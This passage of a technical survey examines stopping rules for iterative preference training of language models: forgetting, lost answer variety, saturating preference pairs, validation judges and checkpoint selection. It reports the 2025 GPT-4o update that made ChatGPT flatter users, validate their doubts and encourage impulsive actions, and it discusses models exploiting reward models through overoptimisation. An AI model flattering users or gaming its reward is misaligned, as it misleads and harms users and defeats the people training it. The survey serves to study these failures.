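Harmon and colleagues used 12 benchmarks to compare almost 30 pairs of models before and after various kinds of further training. Instruction tuning and reasoning training caused low to moderate forgetting overall. Performance fell most on questions about culture and general knowledge, and often improved on mathematics and logic. In the SPPO comparison, by contrast, mathematics fell most under DPO. The abilities most easily lost seem to vary, so the safest approach is to test whichever ones the training data neglects. Some of the losses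 Harmon and colleagues found were again failures to follow instructions. For instance, a model trained on code answered multiple-choice questions with a number instead of the option's letter.

### Predicting forgetting from KL divergence

Running a broad set of benchmarks every few steps takes a lot of compute. *RL's Razor* (2025) offers a measure that takes less. It found that forgetting could be predicted from the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, measured only on prompts from the new task. The relationship was the same for reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting.

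If forgetting rises in proportion to KL divergence, later rounds would cause much more forgetting than early ones. In the idealised rounds described earlier, the third round adds 20 nats of KL divergence, five times as much as the first.

However, KL divergence predicted forgetting less well in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), where the correlation between them was 0.52 across models, methods and data sets, explaining about 27% of the variation. Sometimes a larger KL divergence came with less forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* also notes that most of the evidence in *RL's Razor* came from synthetic tasks. In both papers, reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own answers, caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. A high KL divergence may be a good reason to run the benchmarks sooner, but it can't replace them.

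Forgetting can justify stopping while preference scores are still rising. A team can decide in advance how much decline it will accept in each important ability, test the model several times during the first round, and keep the last checkpoint that stays within those limits. It could instead blend the weights of an earlier and a later model, but Harmon and colleagues found that this did not reliably reduce forgetting.

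### One attempt or many

The stories in the last section, 94% of which began with the same line, are an extreme case of lost variety. In mathematics and programming, researchers can measure a practical consequence of this by giving the model several attempts. Pass@1 is the chance that a single answer is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then for that problem

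$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Here is an invented test with two problems:

| | Chance of solving problem A | Chance of solving problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 30% | 83% |
| After training | 95% | 1% | 48% | 55% |

Training has made the model more reliable on A and almost unable to solve B. This is better on average for a user who wants one answer, but worse for a user who samples ten and checks them, and for the next training round. Ten attempts at B now include a correct answer less than 10% of the time, down from 65%.

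In theory, variety among correct answers need not fall. If the judge gives every correct answer the same score, the exact optimum multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, so their relative proportions don't change. In practice, each round learns from a small sample. If a method appears in 5% of the model's correct solutions, a random sample of ten correct solutions will miss it 60% of the time, and training will then favour the methods that did appear. The next round samples from this narrower mix, so small losses can build up.

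### *Progress or Regress?* and DIVE

*Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) studied three ways of training a model on its own answers. Iterative supervised training uses only the correct answers, iterative DPO pairs correct answers with incorrect ones, and a mixed scheme alternates between the two. All three began with ordinary supervised training on the problems. The experiments used three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and covered common-sense questions, school mathematics, harder mathematics and programming.

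Pass@1 generally rose, then levelled off or dipped slightly after four or five rounds. Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K rose from 61.8% after the initial training to a best of 68.9% with supervised rounds, 71.0% with DPO and 72.8% with the mixture.

Wu, Li and Liu tested whether the models had learned to solve harder problems. They collected the test problems that a later model solved and the first model had failed, then gave the first model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them, so they concluded that the later rounds had mostly taught the model to choose correct answers it could already produce. This evidence is strongest for mathematics and programming, because the common-sense questions have five options and 64 random guesses would almost always include the right one.

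Variety fell steadily under all three schemes, for both correct and incorrect answers. Wu, Li and Liu measured variety by the answers' wording, their similarity in meaning and, in mathematics, the equations they contained. DPO kept slightly more variety of meaning than supervised training did.

The results on unfamiliar problems were mixed. After training on GSM8K, the models took an algebra test with five levels of difficulty from the harder MATH data set. Accuracy fell over the rounds with supervised training and with the mixed scheme, but rose with DPO. Wu, Li and Liu argue that DPO's gain came from easier problems at the expense of harder ones, because the following measure of the gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened:

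$$\text{disparity} = \frac{\text{accuracy on level 1} - \text{accuracy on level 5}}{\text{accuracy on level 1}}$$

The gap by this measure can widen even when the model gets better at hard problems. If accuracy rises from 40% to 50% on level 1 and from 8% to 9% on level 5, the disparity grows from 0.80 to 0.82. Readers would need the accuracy on each level to tell whether DPO made the model worse at any of them.

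Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) tried to preserve variety directly in *DIVE*, training Mistral-7B with DPO for six rounds on GSM8K and, separately, on MATH. In the ordinary loop, variety fell in every round, and it fell further with 50 sampled answers per problem than with 10. Pass@1 usually peaked between rounds four and six, after gains of 10 to 12 points on GSM8K and 2 to 4 on MATH, while pass@50 stayed about the same. Variety among correct answers fell most on the easiest problems, by 44%, compared with 20% on the hardest.

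DIVE keeps the answers from all earlier rounds in one pool, removes extreme outliers, and then picks training examples that differ as much as possible from each other. On GSM8K, with 50 answers per problem, this raised a score for varied wording from 0.309 to 0.448. These are the accuracies from the best round of each method:

| Test | Ordinary loop, pass@1 | DIVE, pass@1 | Ordinary loop, pass@50 | DIVE, pass@50 |
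|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.8 | 72.2 | 97.5 | 97.2 |
| MATH | 18.6 | 19.4 | 60.6 | 58.6 |

More varied text did not help the model solve more problems in 50 attempts. A drop in variety of wording is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost abilities, and is not enough reason on its own to stop training. Varied text may still be useful where users want a choice of answers.

Qin and colleagues also found that lost variety was hard to recover. Keeping the answers from earlier rounds and adding 10 new ones per problem each round gave more variety than sampling up to 60 new answers per problem in the later rounds. It also required fewer answers in total, 60 per problem instead of 210.

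The first response to loss of variety is to change which tests are used. Pass@1 is enough for a product that shows each user a single answer. If users will sample several answers, or if the team plans another round, pass@k is more informative, ideally with separate scores for easy and hard problems. A drop in pass@k at the number of attempts that matters in practice is a reason to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

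### When problems stop producing pairs

When correctness decides the ranking, a problem yields a training pair only if the model answers it correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once. With $k$ attempts, the chance of this is

$$1-p^k-(1-p)^k$$

| Chance of solving the problem on one attempt | 1% | 5% | 50% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting a pair from ten attempts | 10% | 40% | 99.8% | 40% | 10% |

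Problems that the model nearly always solves yield few preference pairs, as do problems it almost never solves. Successful training moves more problems into the first group, so the supply of pairs shrinks even though nothing has gone wrong. Qin and colleagues skipped every problem whose answers were all correct or all incorrect.

Sampling more attempts per problem can help for a while. At a 99% success rate, 50 attempts include both a success and a failure, which a preference pair requires, 39% of the time. A higher sampling temperature also makes mixed results more likely, which may be why Tu and colleagues saw further gains after raising it.

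Saturation is harder to notice in open-ended chat because a reward model can always rank one answer best and another worst, even if all 16 are about equally good. The number of pairs stays the same, but more of the rankings reflect the reward model's errors. Further rounds may then turn a harmless plateau into overoptimisation.

### New problems in each round

Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, continued for longer than most teams. In the first round of their mathematics runs, answers from GPT-4o served as the labels. After that, each model sampled many solutions to a problem and treated its own most common final answer as correct. Llama-3.1-8B received new problems in each of these later rounds, drawn from a collection of about 790,000. Mathstral-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, trained on the same 300,000 or so problems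 every time. These are their scores on MATH:

| Model | Before DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, new problems | 53.8 | 55.0 | 55.9 | 56.6 | 57.0 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
| Mathstral, same problems | 61.4 | 66.7 | 67.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | not run | not run |

Llama improved in every round. Its later gains are too small to interpret individually, but the 2.8 points it gained after the first round are nearly three standard errors on a test of 5,000 problems. Mathstral's 0.4-point drop could easily be chance, and its score on a college mathematics test still rose slightly in that round.

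The comparison supports using new problems but does not isolate their effect, because the two runs also used different models and collections. Mathstral did not improve when Jiao and colleagues tried the collection that had worked for Llama, so new problems evidently have to suit the model.

Jiao and colleagues write that repeated training on a fixed set of prompts leads to overfitting. They base this on programming tasks, where the models labelled their own data by writing test cases and choosing the correct outputs by majority vote. The share of these test cases that agreed with a known correct program rose from 62.7% to 66.8% after one round, then stayed there. They reason that the model could not collect any more correct examples and would stop learning. By the definitions used here, this is saturation, and calling it overfitting might lead a team to stop training when it should look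 for new problems.

A model that labels its own answers by majority vote can also run out of preference pairs when its answers are wrong. If all its solutions to a problem reach the same wrong answer, the vote marks them all as correct, leaving no rejected answer to form a pair.

### Predicting the plateau from the solver-verifier gap

A self-labelling model can improve only as long as it is better at picking good answers than at writing them. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) expresses this idea in equations. The solver is the model writing one answer. The verifier is the same model writing 16 answers, grading them, discarding those with low grades, and keeping the remaining answer with the highest average probability per token. Training then makes the kept answers more probable.

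Let $U_s$ be the average uncertainty of the solver's answers, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives them, and $U_v$ the same for the verifier's answers. Lower values are meant to indicate greater ability. The gap $G = U_s - U_v$ drives learning:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad E \approx kG - b$$

Time $t$ counts passes through the prompts. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast the solver and verifier improve, and $k$ and $b$ describe how the size of the gap affects progress. Sun and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, so the solver gradually catches up. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

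$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -(\alpha-\beta)(kG-b)$$

The gap therefore shrinks exponentially towards $b/k$, where learning stops. Let $\delta = G_0 - b/k$ be the part of the starting gap that training can use up. The solver's uncertainty follows

$$U_s(t) = U_{s,\infty} + \frac{\alpha\,\delta}{\alpha-\beta}\,e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}, \qquad U_{s,\infty} = U_s(0) - \frac{\alpha\,\delta}{\alpha-\beta}$$

In an invented example, the solver starts at 100 nats and the verifier at 60, and learning stops at a gap of 10, so $\delta$ is 30. If $\alpha$ is three times $\beta$, the solver levels off at 55 nats and the verifier at 45. If $k(\alpha-\beta)$ is 0.25, the solver reaches 58.7 nats after ten passes, and further training of this kind could lower that by at most another 3.7 nats.

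The equations also give a stopping time. The gap comes within $\epsilon$ of its limit once

$$t > \frac{\ln(\delta/\epsilon)}{k(\alpha-\beta)}$$

With $\epsilon$ set to 1 nat, the formula gives 13.6 passes in the example. Sun and colleagues suggest training for a few passes, fitting the constants to the results, and then using the formula to choose the total number of passes.

They tested the model on Phi and Llama language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, mostly in mathematics. Over ten passes, exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. Phi-4-mini's accuracy on its training problems rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K. But they fitted the curves to all ten passes, so the good fit shows that the shape is right but not that the first few passes can predict the plateau. The runs used supervised training on the chosen answers,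 and training on preference pairs may follow a different curve.

A more serious problem is that uncertainty can keep falling while accuracy gets worse. This happened on MATH with Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini after several passes. Sun and colleagues suspect that the models had selected confident but wrong answers. Uncertainty and accuracy were strongly negatively correlated for most combinations of model and data set, but the correlation was slightly positive for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH. A team using the formula would have kept training that model while its accuracy fell. Pass@k at large $k$ also dropped slightly over the ten passes.

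In a separate comparison, a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning improved much more slowly than earlier versions of the same model. The theory predicts this slowdown when most of the gap has been closed.

Answers from another model can change the level at which accuracy plateaus. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the self-selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. Llama-3.2-3B's final accuracy on MATH rose from 49.2% to an average of 52.5%, and the timing of the new answers (early, late or throughout) made only a modest difference. On GSM8K, the same substitution lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

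### Choosing a response

Forgetting is the clearest reason to stop, because further training on the same preferences will probably not restore the lost abilities. Loss of variety needs different tests, because the harm it does depends on how many attempts the model will get. When useful examples run out, training needs new data, either problems that the model solves only some of the time or labels from a better source.

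A plateau in pass@1 is not enough to show that the model has run out of useful problems, so the team should also count how many problems still produce both correct and incorrect answers. If few do, new problems are worth trying. If most still do, something else is limiting progress, perhaps the labels or the training settings, and new problems of the same kind may change little.

When no suitable data is available, it is sensible to stop at the plateau, even though nothing has declined yet, because another round would bring little gain and would still risk forgetting and overoptimisation.

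## Stopping when held-out scores fall

Early stopping is a common method that tests a neural network at intervals on examples kept out of the training set and ends training when the results get worse. Researchers developed it for networks that learn from fixed examples with known answers. Preference training violates several of its assumptions, but keeping the best checkpoint is still worthwhile.

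### Classical early stopping

*Early Stopping* (Prechelt, 1998) starts from the textbook method, in which a developer sets aside about a third of the data as a validation set, measures the error on it every few epochs, stops training the first time the error rises, and keeps the weights from the previous check.

Stopping when validation error rises would be ideal if the error fell smoothly to a single low point, but real curves are bumpy. One of Prechelt's curves had 16 local low points before severe overfitting began at around epoch 400. The lowest was at epoch 205, but it improved the error by only 1.1% over stopping just after the first deep dip, at epoch 45. Training until epoch 400 to be sure of finding the lowest point would have taken about seven times as long as stopping after that first dip.

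A practical rule therefore tolerates some bad results. One option is to measure how far the latest validation error $E(t)$ lies above the lowest error so far, as a percentage,

$$GL(t) = 100\left(\frac{E(t)}{\min_{t' \le t} E(t')} - 1\right)$$

and to stop when this exceeds a threshold such as 5%. Another is to stop when the error has risen at several checks in a row. Many current tools instead stop after a set number of checks without a new best result, and call that number the patience.

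A rule that counts declines in a row can stop training at a different point from one that counts checks without a new best. Suppose a model's scores are 50, 60, 55, 57, 54 and 56, where higher is better. A rule that stops after two checks without a new best, called a patience of two, ends training at 57 because neither 55 nor 57 beats 60. A rule that waits for two declines in a row doesn't stop this run, because the score rises after each decline.

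However the run ends, Prechelt's procedure returns the checkpoint with the lowest validation error, not the last one. Waiting longer therefore takes more time but does little harm to quality. Prechelt compared 14 stopping rules on 1,296 training runs with small networks. Slower rules lowered the error by about 4% on average but took about four times as long. In about 80% of runs, the slowest rules matched the best result that any rule reached, while the fastest did so in about 60%.

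Stopping early can also bring little benefit. Amari, Murata and colleagues showed in *Statistical Theory of Overtraining* (1995) that with a very large training set, early stopping barely reduces the error on new examples, even if the developer knows the ideal moment to stop. But their theory covers overfitting, not overoptimisation, where more data of the same kind may not help and stopping at the right time can matter much more.

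### Old pairs and new answers

Each validation example in Prechelt's experiments had the same correct output at every check, but preference training has to be judged by the quality of the model's current answers, which change as it learns. A team can hold back some old preference pairs and measure the DPO loss on them, or hold back prompts and have a judge compare the model's new answers at each check.

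Measuring the loss on old pairs takes little compute, because the model writes nothing new. But this loss can rise even when the model ranks answers as well as before. Suppose a model ranks 80% of the held-out pairs correctly by a margin $m$ and the other 20% wrongly by the same margin, where $m$ is the quantity inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss. The average loss is then

$$0.8\log(1+e^{-m}) + 0.2\log(1+e^{m})$$

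The loss is 0.69 at $m = 0$, 0.50 at $m = 1.4$ and 0.82 at $m = 4$. Ranking accuracy stays at 80% as $m$ goes from 1.4 to 4, so the loss rises only because the model becomes more confident about the pairs it gets wrong. A rule based on validation loss would stop training near $m = 1.4$, even if the model's answers were still improving.

*Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives an example of this mismatch from supervised training of models that use tools. Selecting checkpoints by validation loss would have meant choosing step 600 for every model. For three of the models, checkpoints from several points in training were also tested on four agent benchmarks. One did best at step 600, but the other two did best at the final step, 1,396, although their validation loss had been rising since step 600.

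Preference margins can mislead in the opposite direction. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO settings and found that a model could separate winning from losing answers by a wide margin while unlearning correct behaviour. One setting reduced the model's score on banking tasks to 0.01. Rafailov and colleagues similarly found that neither the loss nor ranking accuracy tracked the win rate closely.

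### A validation judge with the same faults

Judging new answers solves the problem of outdated pairs, but a judge that also supplied the training signal can't reveal overoptimisation, even on new prompts.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) shows how much such a validation score can miss. Its models learned to reconstruct a text from the activations of a language model that had read it. Training ran for up to six rounds of DPO, stopped when the validation gain between rounds became small, and returned the checkpoint with the best validation score. Qwen3-32B both supplied most of the reward and graded how much of the text's content the reconstructions preserved.

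One model's score on that measure rose from 0.389 before DPO to 0.472 after one round and 0.624 at the chosen checkpoint, but reconstructions also became longer and more repetitive over the rounds. On one-sentence summaries of patient notes, a version trained for four rounds recovered the patient's main complaint more often than the model had before DPO, but simple rule-based checks found large losses in accuracy on sex and age. The share of reconstructions with the patient's correct sex fell from 96% to 70%, the same as guessing without the text, and the share with an age within two years of the correct one fell from 49% to 27%.

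The paper attributes these losses to rewards that rarely emphasised such details. The notes also differed from the training texts, which may explain some of the losses. Either way, more patience would not have helped, because the validation score did not measure what was getting worse.

### Tests that peak at different times

Early stopping also relies on a single score, but a chat model's many skills can peak at different points in training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its family of open models, tested this by running DPO on different numbers of preference pairs. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then levelled off or fell. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, were still rising at that point.

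*POET* (2025) found a similar split in a system that rewrites prompts for image generators. All its measures improved for six rounds of DPO. After that, image quality and aesthetics declined, while the match between image and text kept improving. The six rounds had covered the data set exactly once, so repeated data may have contributed to the decline.

A rule that watches one test may therefore stop a run that is improving in other ways. Here are some scores from *Olmo 3* for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after DPO, after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and after 2,300 steps:

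| Test | After DPO | 750 steps | 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Safety | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

A rule that stops training after two declines in a row on AlpacaEval would have ended this run early and missed much of the gain on IFBench. A rule based on the average of the four scores would have let it continue. The team has to make this choice itself, because it depends on what the model is for. The limits on decline suggested earlier for forgetting can help here too, provided the team sets them before it sees the results.

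### Choosing checkpoints on the same test

Each time a team uses a test to choose a checkpoint, the chosen checkpoint's score becomes a less reliable estimate of its quality. Suppose a team saves ten equally good checkpoints, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On average, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high, compared with about 1.3 points if there are only three checkpoints. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 because the checkpoints answer the same prompts, the bias for ten checkpoints falls to about 1.6 points.

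Choosing a checkpoint this way does no harm in this example, since all the checkpoints are equally good, but it is misleading to report the chosen checkpoint's score as the model's result or compare it with the score of a method that had fewer checkpoints to choose from. If the team then adjusts its prompts, penalty and learning rate on the same test, it may also start to fit that test's particular questions. The paper with 16 DPO settings ran them all on the full tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, so its best results there are probably slightly better than they would be on new tasks.

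A separate validation set avoids most of this. *AIPO: Learning to Reason from Active Interaction* (2026), which is unrelated to the AIPO loss described earlier, held back part of its training corpus and tested every method on it every ten steps. It kept the checkpoint with the best validation score, never used the test sets to choose, and did the same for its baselines, which makes the comparison fairer. *Olmo 3* likewise used one benchmark during development and kept another unseen for the stage that taught its base models to read long documents. But it chose its DPO checkpoints partly on the same benchmark suite that it reported.

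### EvalStop's two-decline rule

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how well a simple stopping rule tells declining RLHF runs from healthy ones. The rule ends a run when its score on an outside benchmark falls at two checks in a row, then returns the best checkpoint. Prechelt had tested the same condition with validation error. Zhang and colleagues designed their version for companies that train many customers' models on a shared cluster, where ending one run frees processors for the others.

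They tested it in a simulator with 200 training jobs, 80% of them RLHF. In about 60% of the RLHF runs, the benchmark score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the rest, it rose until the end, apart from noise. The software checked each RLHF run after every 15% of its planned training and had no information about which of the two patterns the run would follow.

The alternatives were to stop every RLHF run at a fixed point or to stop a run when its training loss improved by less than 2% over three checks. Precision is the share of stopped runs that were declining runs, and recall is the share of declining runs that the rule stopped.

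| Rule | Precision | Recall | False alarms | Planned compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 50% of the run | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% | 46.5% |
| Stop at 65% of the run | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% | 31.7% |
| Loss plateau | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% | 3.2% |
| Two declines in a row | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% | 9.9% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the false-alarm rate as the share of healthy RLHF runs that a rule stops. Their figures for the fixed-point rules don't fit that description, because those rules stop every RLHF run and should have a rate of 100%. The figures make sense if the total also includes the other kinds of job, which those rules don't stop. Among healthy RLHF runs only, the two-decline rule's false-alarm rate would be about 2.3%, which is still low.

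The loss-plateau rule did badly because the simulated loss levelled off at about the same point in both kinds of run. The two-decline rule did well because the declining runs had a clear, lasting fall built in. Zhang and colleagues based that fall on the overoptimisation curves of Gao and colleagues. They say the main missing evidence is a test on real training records. The simulation shows that the rule can detect such a decline, but not how often real runs decline in this way.

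Noise makes the rule less accurate. In the simulator, scores fell by 0.10 to 0.30 after their peak. With random errors of 0.05 in each score, precision was 91.3% and recall was 88.9%, and with errors of 0.12, they were 81.1% and 69.6%. The AlpacaEval declines discussed earlier ranged from about one to eight times the standard error of a single score, so noise of 0.05 or more is probably closer to real conditions than the almost noiseless settings where the rule did best.

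The simulated healthy runs also kept improving, whereas many real runs level off. If a model has stopped changing and its scores vary independently around the same level, any three consecutive scores have a one-in-six chance of falling twice. Over six checks, the chance of seeing two declines in a row is 52%. Stopping at a plateau does little harm if the team keeps the best checkpoint, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the two declines that overoptimisation had begun.

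Requiring more declines before stopping and checking less often both made the rule slower to act. The rule stopped an average of 127 jobs when it required one decline, but only 93 with two, 57 with three and 2 with four, because few checks remained after the peak. Checking every 5% of the run saved 24.1% of the planned compute, while checking every 30% saved only 0.7%.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well each rule classified runs, not the quality of the models it returned, so their results may exaggerate the weakness of the fixed-point rules. Stopping a healthy run at 65% loses some later improvement, but the loss may be small if most of the gain came early. To choose between the rules, a team would need to know how much quality each one loses and how much compute it saves.

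### Two declines in a three-round run

The two-decline rule has even fewer scores to use if a team tests only at the end of each round. Of the seven AlpacaEval declines listed earlier in standard errors, it would have detected two, in the Mistral IPO run and Zephyr's self-grading run. In both cases it would have stopped training after round three, which was the last round anyway. It would also have missed the decline in the iterative DPO baseline of *TPMM-DPO*, whose win rate peaked at 28.7% in round two and fell to 23.4% in round three. Saving every round's model and returning the best one would have avoided all these losses.

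Stopping after one decline would have saved a round in the IPO and self-grading runs, but it can also end training too soon. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), the scores of an iterative method called XPO fell on both AlpacaEval measures in round two and recovered in round three. These scores were averages over three training runs, so the dip is less likely to be due to a single unlucky run.

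It is better to test several times within each round, partly because this can catch early peaks like those Rafailov and colleagues found a quarter of the way through the first epoch. But frequent testing takes more compute. *Olmo 3* reports that evaluation took 10% to 20% of the compute while the team was developing its recipe on a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also point out that frequent validation takes a lot of compute and requires a good validation set, but that the last checkpoint isn't guaranteed to be good. A team could run a small, stable test often and save the full set of benchmarks for checkpoints that look promising.

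Some tests are much better than others for detecting a fall in held-out scores, because their scores vary less between repeated runs. When the *Olmo 3* team ran its evaluations three times on each of 14 models, the standard deviation of scores for the same model was 1.2 points on its version of AlpacaEval, 1.5 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and only 0.25 on the MATH benchmark. A one-point drop is therefore stronger evidence of a real decline on MATH than on GPQA, and a single stopping threshold would not suit all tests.

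### What a hosted validation-loss rule decides

Together AI, a company that trains models for customers, offers classical early stopping for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The customer uploads a validation file and chooses the number of checks and the patience, which is how long the validation loss may go without improving. Once that limit is reached, the service ends the job, returns the checkpoint with the lowest loss and refunds the unused steps.

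In the company's example, a customer requests five epochs, or 120 steps, with a patience of two. The loss is lowest at step 48, the end of the second epoch, and does not improve at the next two checks, so training ends at step 72 and the customer receives the model from step 48.

For DPO, this can prevent needless passes over the same pairs, but it has the weaknesses of validation loss described above. It also works only within a single job on a fixed data set. A customer who trains in rounds could use it in each one, but not to decide whether to generate new answers and start another round.

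### How developers choose a checkpoint

In its DPO stage, *Olmo 3* made one pass over the preference data and controlled the amount of training by changing the size of the data set. The team trained models with different data sizes and learning rates, then compared them on benchmarks and by talking to them, which the report calls "vibe tests". For the chat model, the team ran reinforcement learning on two DPO checkpoints, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but made a better impression in conversation. It then chose the final model by average score, answer length and more vibe tests.

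The team trains several models for different lengths of time and picks one afterwards, which amounts to early stopping without a stopping signal. This takes more compute than ending a single run early, but a temporary dip in scores can't end training too soon. The team stopped the reinforcement learning run on the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after 2,300 steps because of limited compute, and reported that performance had not fully levelled off.

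*Rufus-Air*, Amazon's 2026 recipe, trains the model in eight stages. The instruction-following stage ran for 90 steps and handed its last checkpoint to the next stage, while the coding-agent stage ran for as long as the available compute allowed. RLHF came last because its reward model was the easiest training signal to exploit. This order limited how long the model trained on exploitable rewards, without anyone having to detect a decline in held-out scores.

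The released model came from iteration 29 of the RLHF run, but the report does not explain why the team chose that point. The team checked the model on Arena-Hard prompts every five steps, using the same reward model that supplied the training signal. A separate judge then compared the models from before and after the stage. The win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. These gains are good evidence that the stage helped, but not that iteration 29 was better than an earlier or later one.

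The recipe also shows how gaps between tests can make a drop hard to trace. The model scored 67.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, after the coding stage and 65.6% at the end. It went through two more stages between those tests, and the team didn't run the benchmark after the first. They therefore couldn't tell which stage caused the drop, although a change of this size could also be chance.

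*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer sequence at Meta, with 15 generations of models for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each generation, the team collected new conversations, retrained its reward models and trained a new chat model with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The team compared intermediate checkpoints as well as final candidates before choosing a model to release.

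The team used a reward model that scores each answer separately to guide the reinforcement learning. To choose a checkpoint, they also used a second reward model that compares two answers directly. This offers some protection against exploiting the first, but the two may well share some faults because both started from the same Llama model and learned from preference data that the team had collected.

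The final check was a week-long A/B test, in which randomly chosen groups of users received either the new model or the old one. Seven of the eight models released after the public launch increased user engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how widely people used the product and 19.4% in how deeply they engaged. Evidently, many rounds can succeed when each has new data and a retrained judge, but this is little evidence of how many would work with a fixed judge. Engagement is also a narrow measure of quality, since people may keep talking to a model that flatters them.

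### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a fault of this kind in an update to GPT-4o that reached ChatGPT in April 2025. The update made the model much more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

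Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in such tests too, so the test probably shared a bias with the new reward. None of the launch evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and launched it.

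The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday.

The account does not describe how sycophancy changed during training, so it is not evidence that the run was too long. An earlier checkpoint might have had the same fault. But the evaluations and user ratings that OpenAI consulted showed no decline that could have triggered a stopping rule. In this case, the testers' impressions were more informative than the scores, which supports the use of conversation tests in *Olmo 3*.

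After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

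## Stopping on warning signs inside the training run

A reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from. As training makes such answers more common, a team may be able to notice the change before any outside score falls. EvalStop, the rule Zhang and colleagues tested, needs a benchmark score at every check. Other signals need only the model's own probabilities, a few extra reward models or the judge's internal state. None of these measures quality directly, so it is hard to know what level of the signal should end the run.

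### A limit on KL divergence

The simplest signal is the KL divergence from the initial model. The team estimates it from the current model's answers to a sample of prompts and ends training when the estimate passes a limit. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty already computes the necessary probabilities, so checking the limit takes almost no extra compute. In offline DPO, the model doesn't generate answers during training, so the team has to sample some for the estimate. The team can't use the log ratios on the stored pairs instead, because the KL divergence is an average over the current model's own answers.

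Quality tends to rise and then fall as KL divergence grows, so a limit on KL divergence can end training before the decline, but only if the team knows roughly where quality peaks.

The peak's position depends on the training method and the judge. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used both best-of-n sampling and PPO. Picking the best of 12,500 answers per prompt gave a KL divergence of only 8.4 nats, while the scale for the PPO runs extended to about 150. With a single reward model, PPO stopped overoptimising only at a KL penalty weight of 0.2, which greatly reduced quality. With several reward models combined cautiously, a weight of 0.01 was enough. A KL distance that is safe with one judge can apparently be too large, or needlessly small, with another.

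Answer length also affects the measured divergence, because an answer's log ratio is a sum over its tokens. At 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token answer contributes 20 nats and a 400-token answer contributes 40. A per-token limit avoids this, but it may not be sensitive enough when the problem is that answers are getting longer.

In iterative training, the team also has to measure KL divergence from the initial model rather than from the previous round's model. In the idealised rounds described earlier, the divergence from the initial model reached 36 nats by round three. Measured from the previous round's model, it would be 4 nats every time, so a limit of 10 nats would never end the training.

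Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, raise the further objection that two models at the same KL divergence can differ in quality, because one may have had longer to find the best answers available at that distance. This may matter little in practice, since Gao and colleagues found the same gold score at a given KL divergence with or without a KL penalty. A more serious problem is that a model has to move away from its starting point to improve at all, and KL divergence doesn't measure whether the changes are good or bad.

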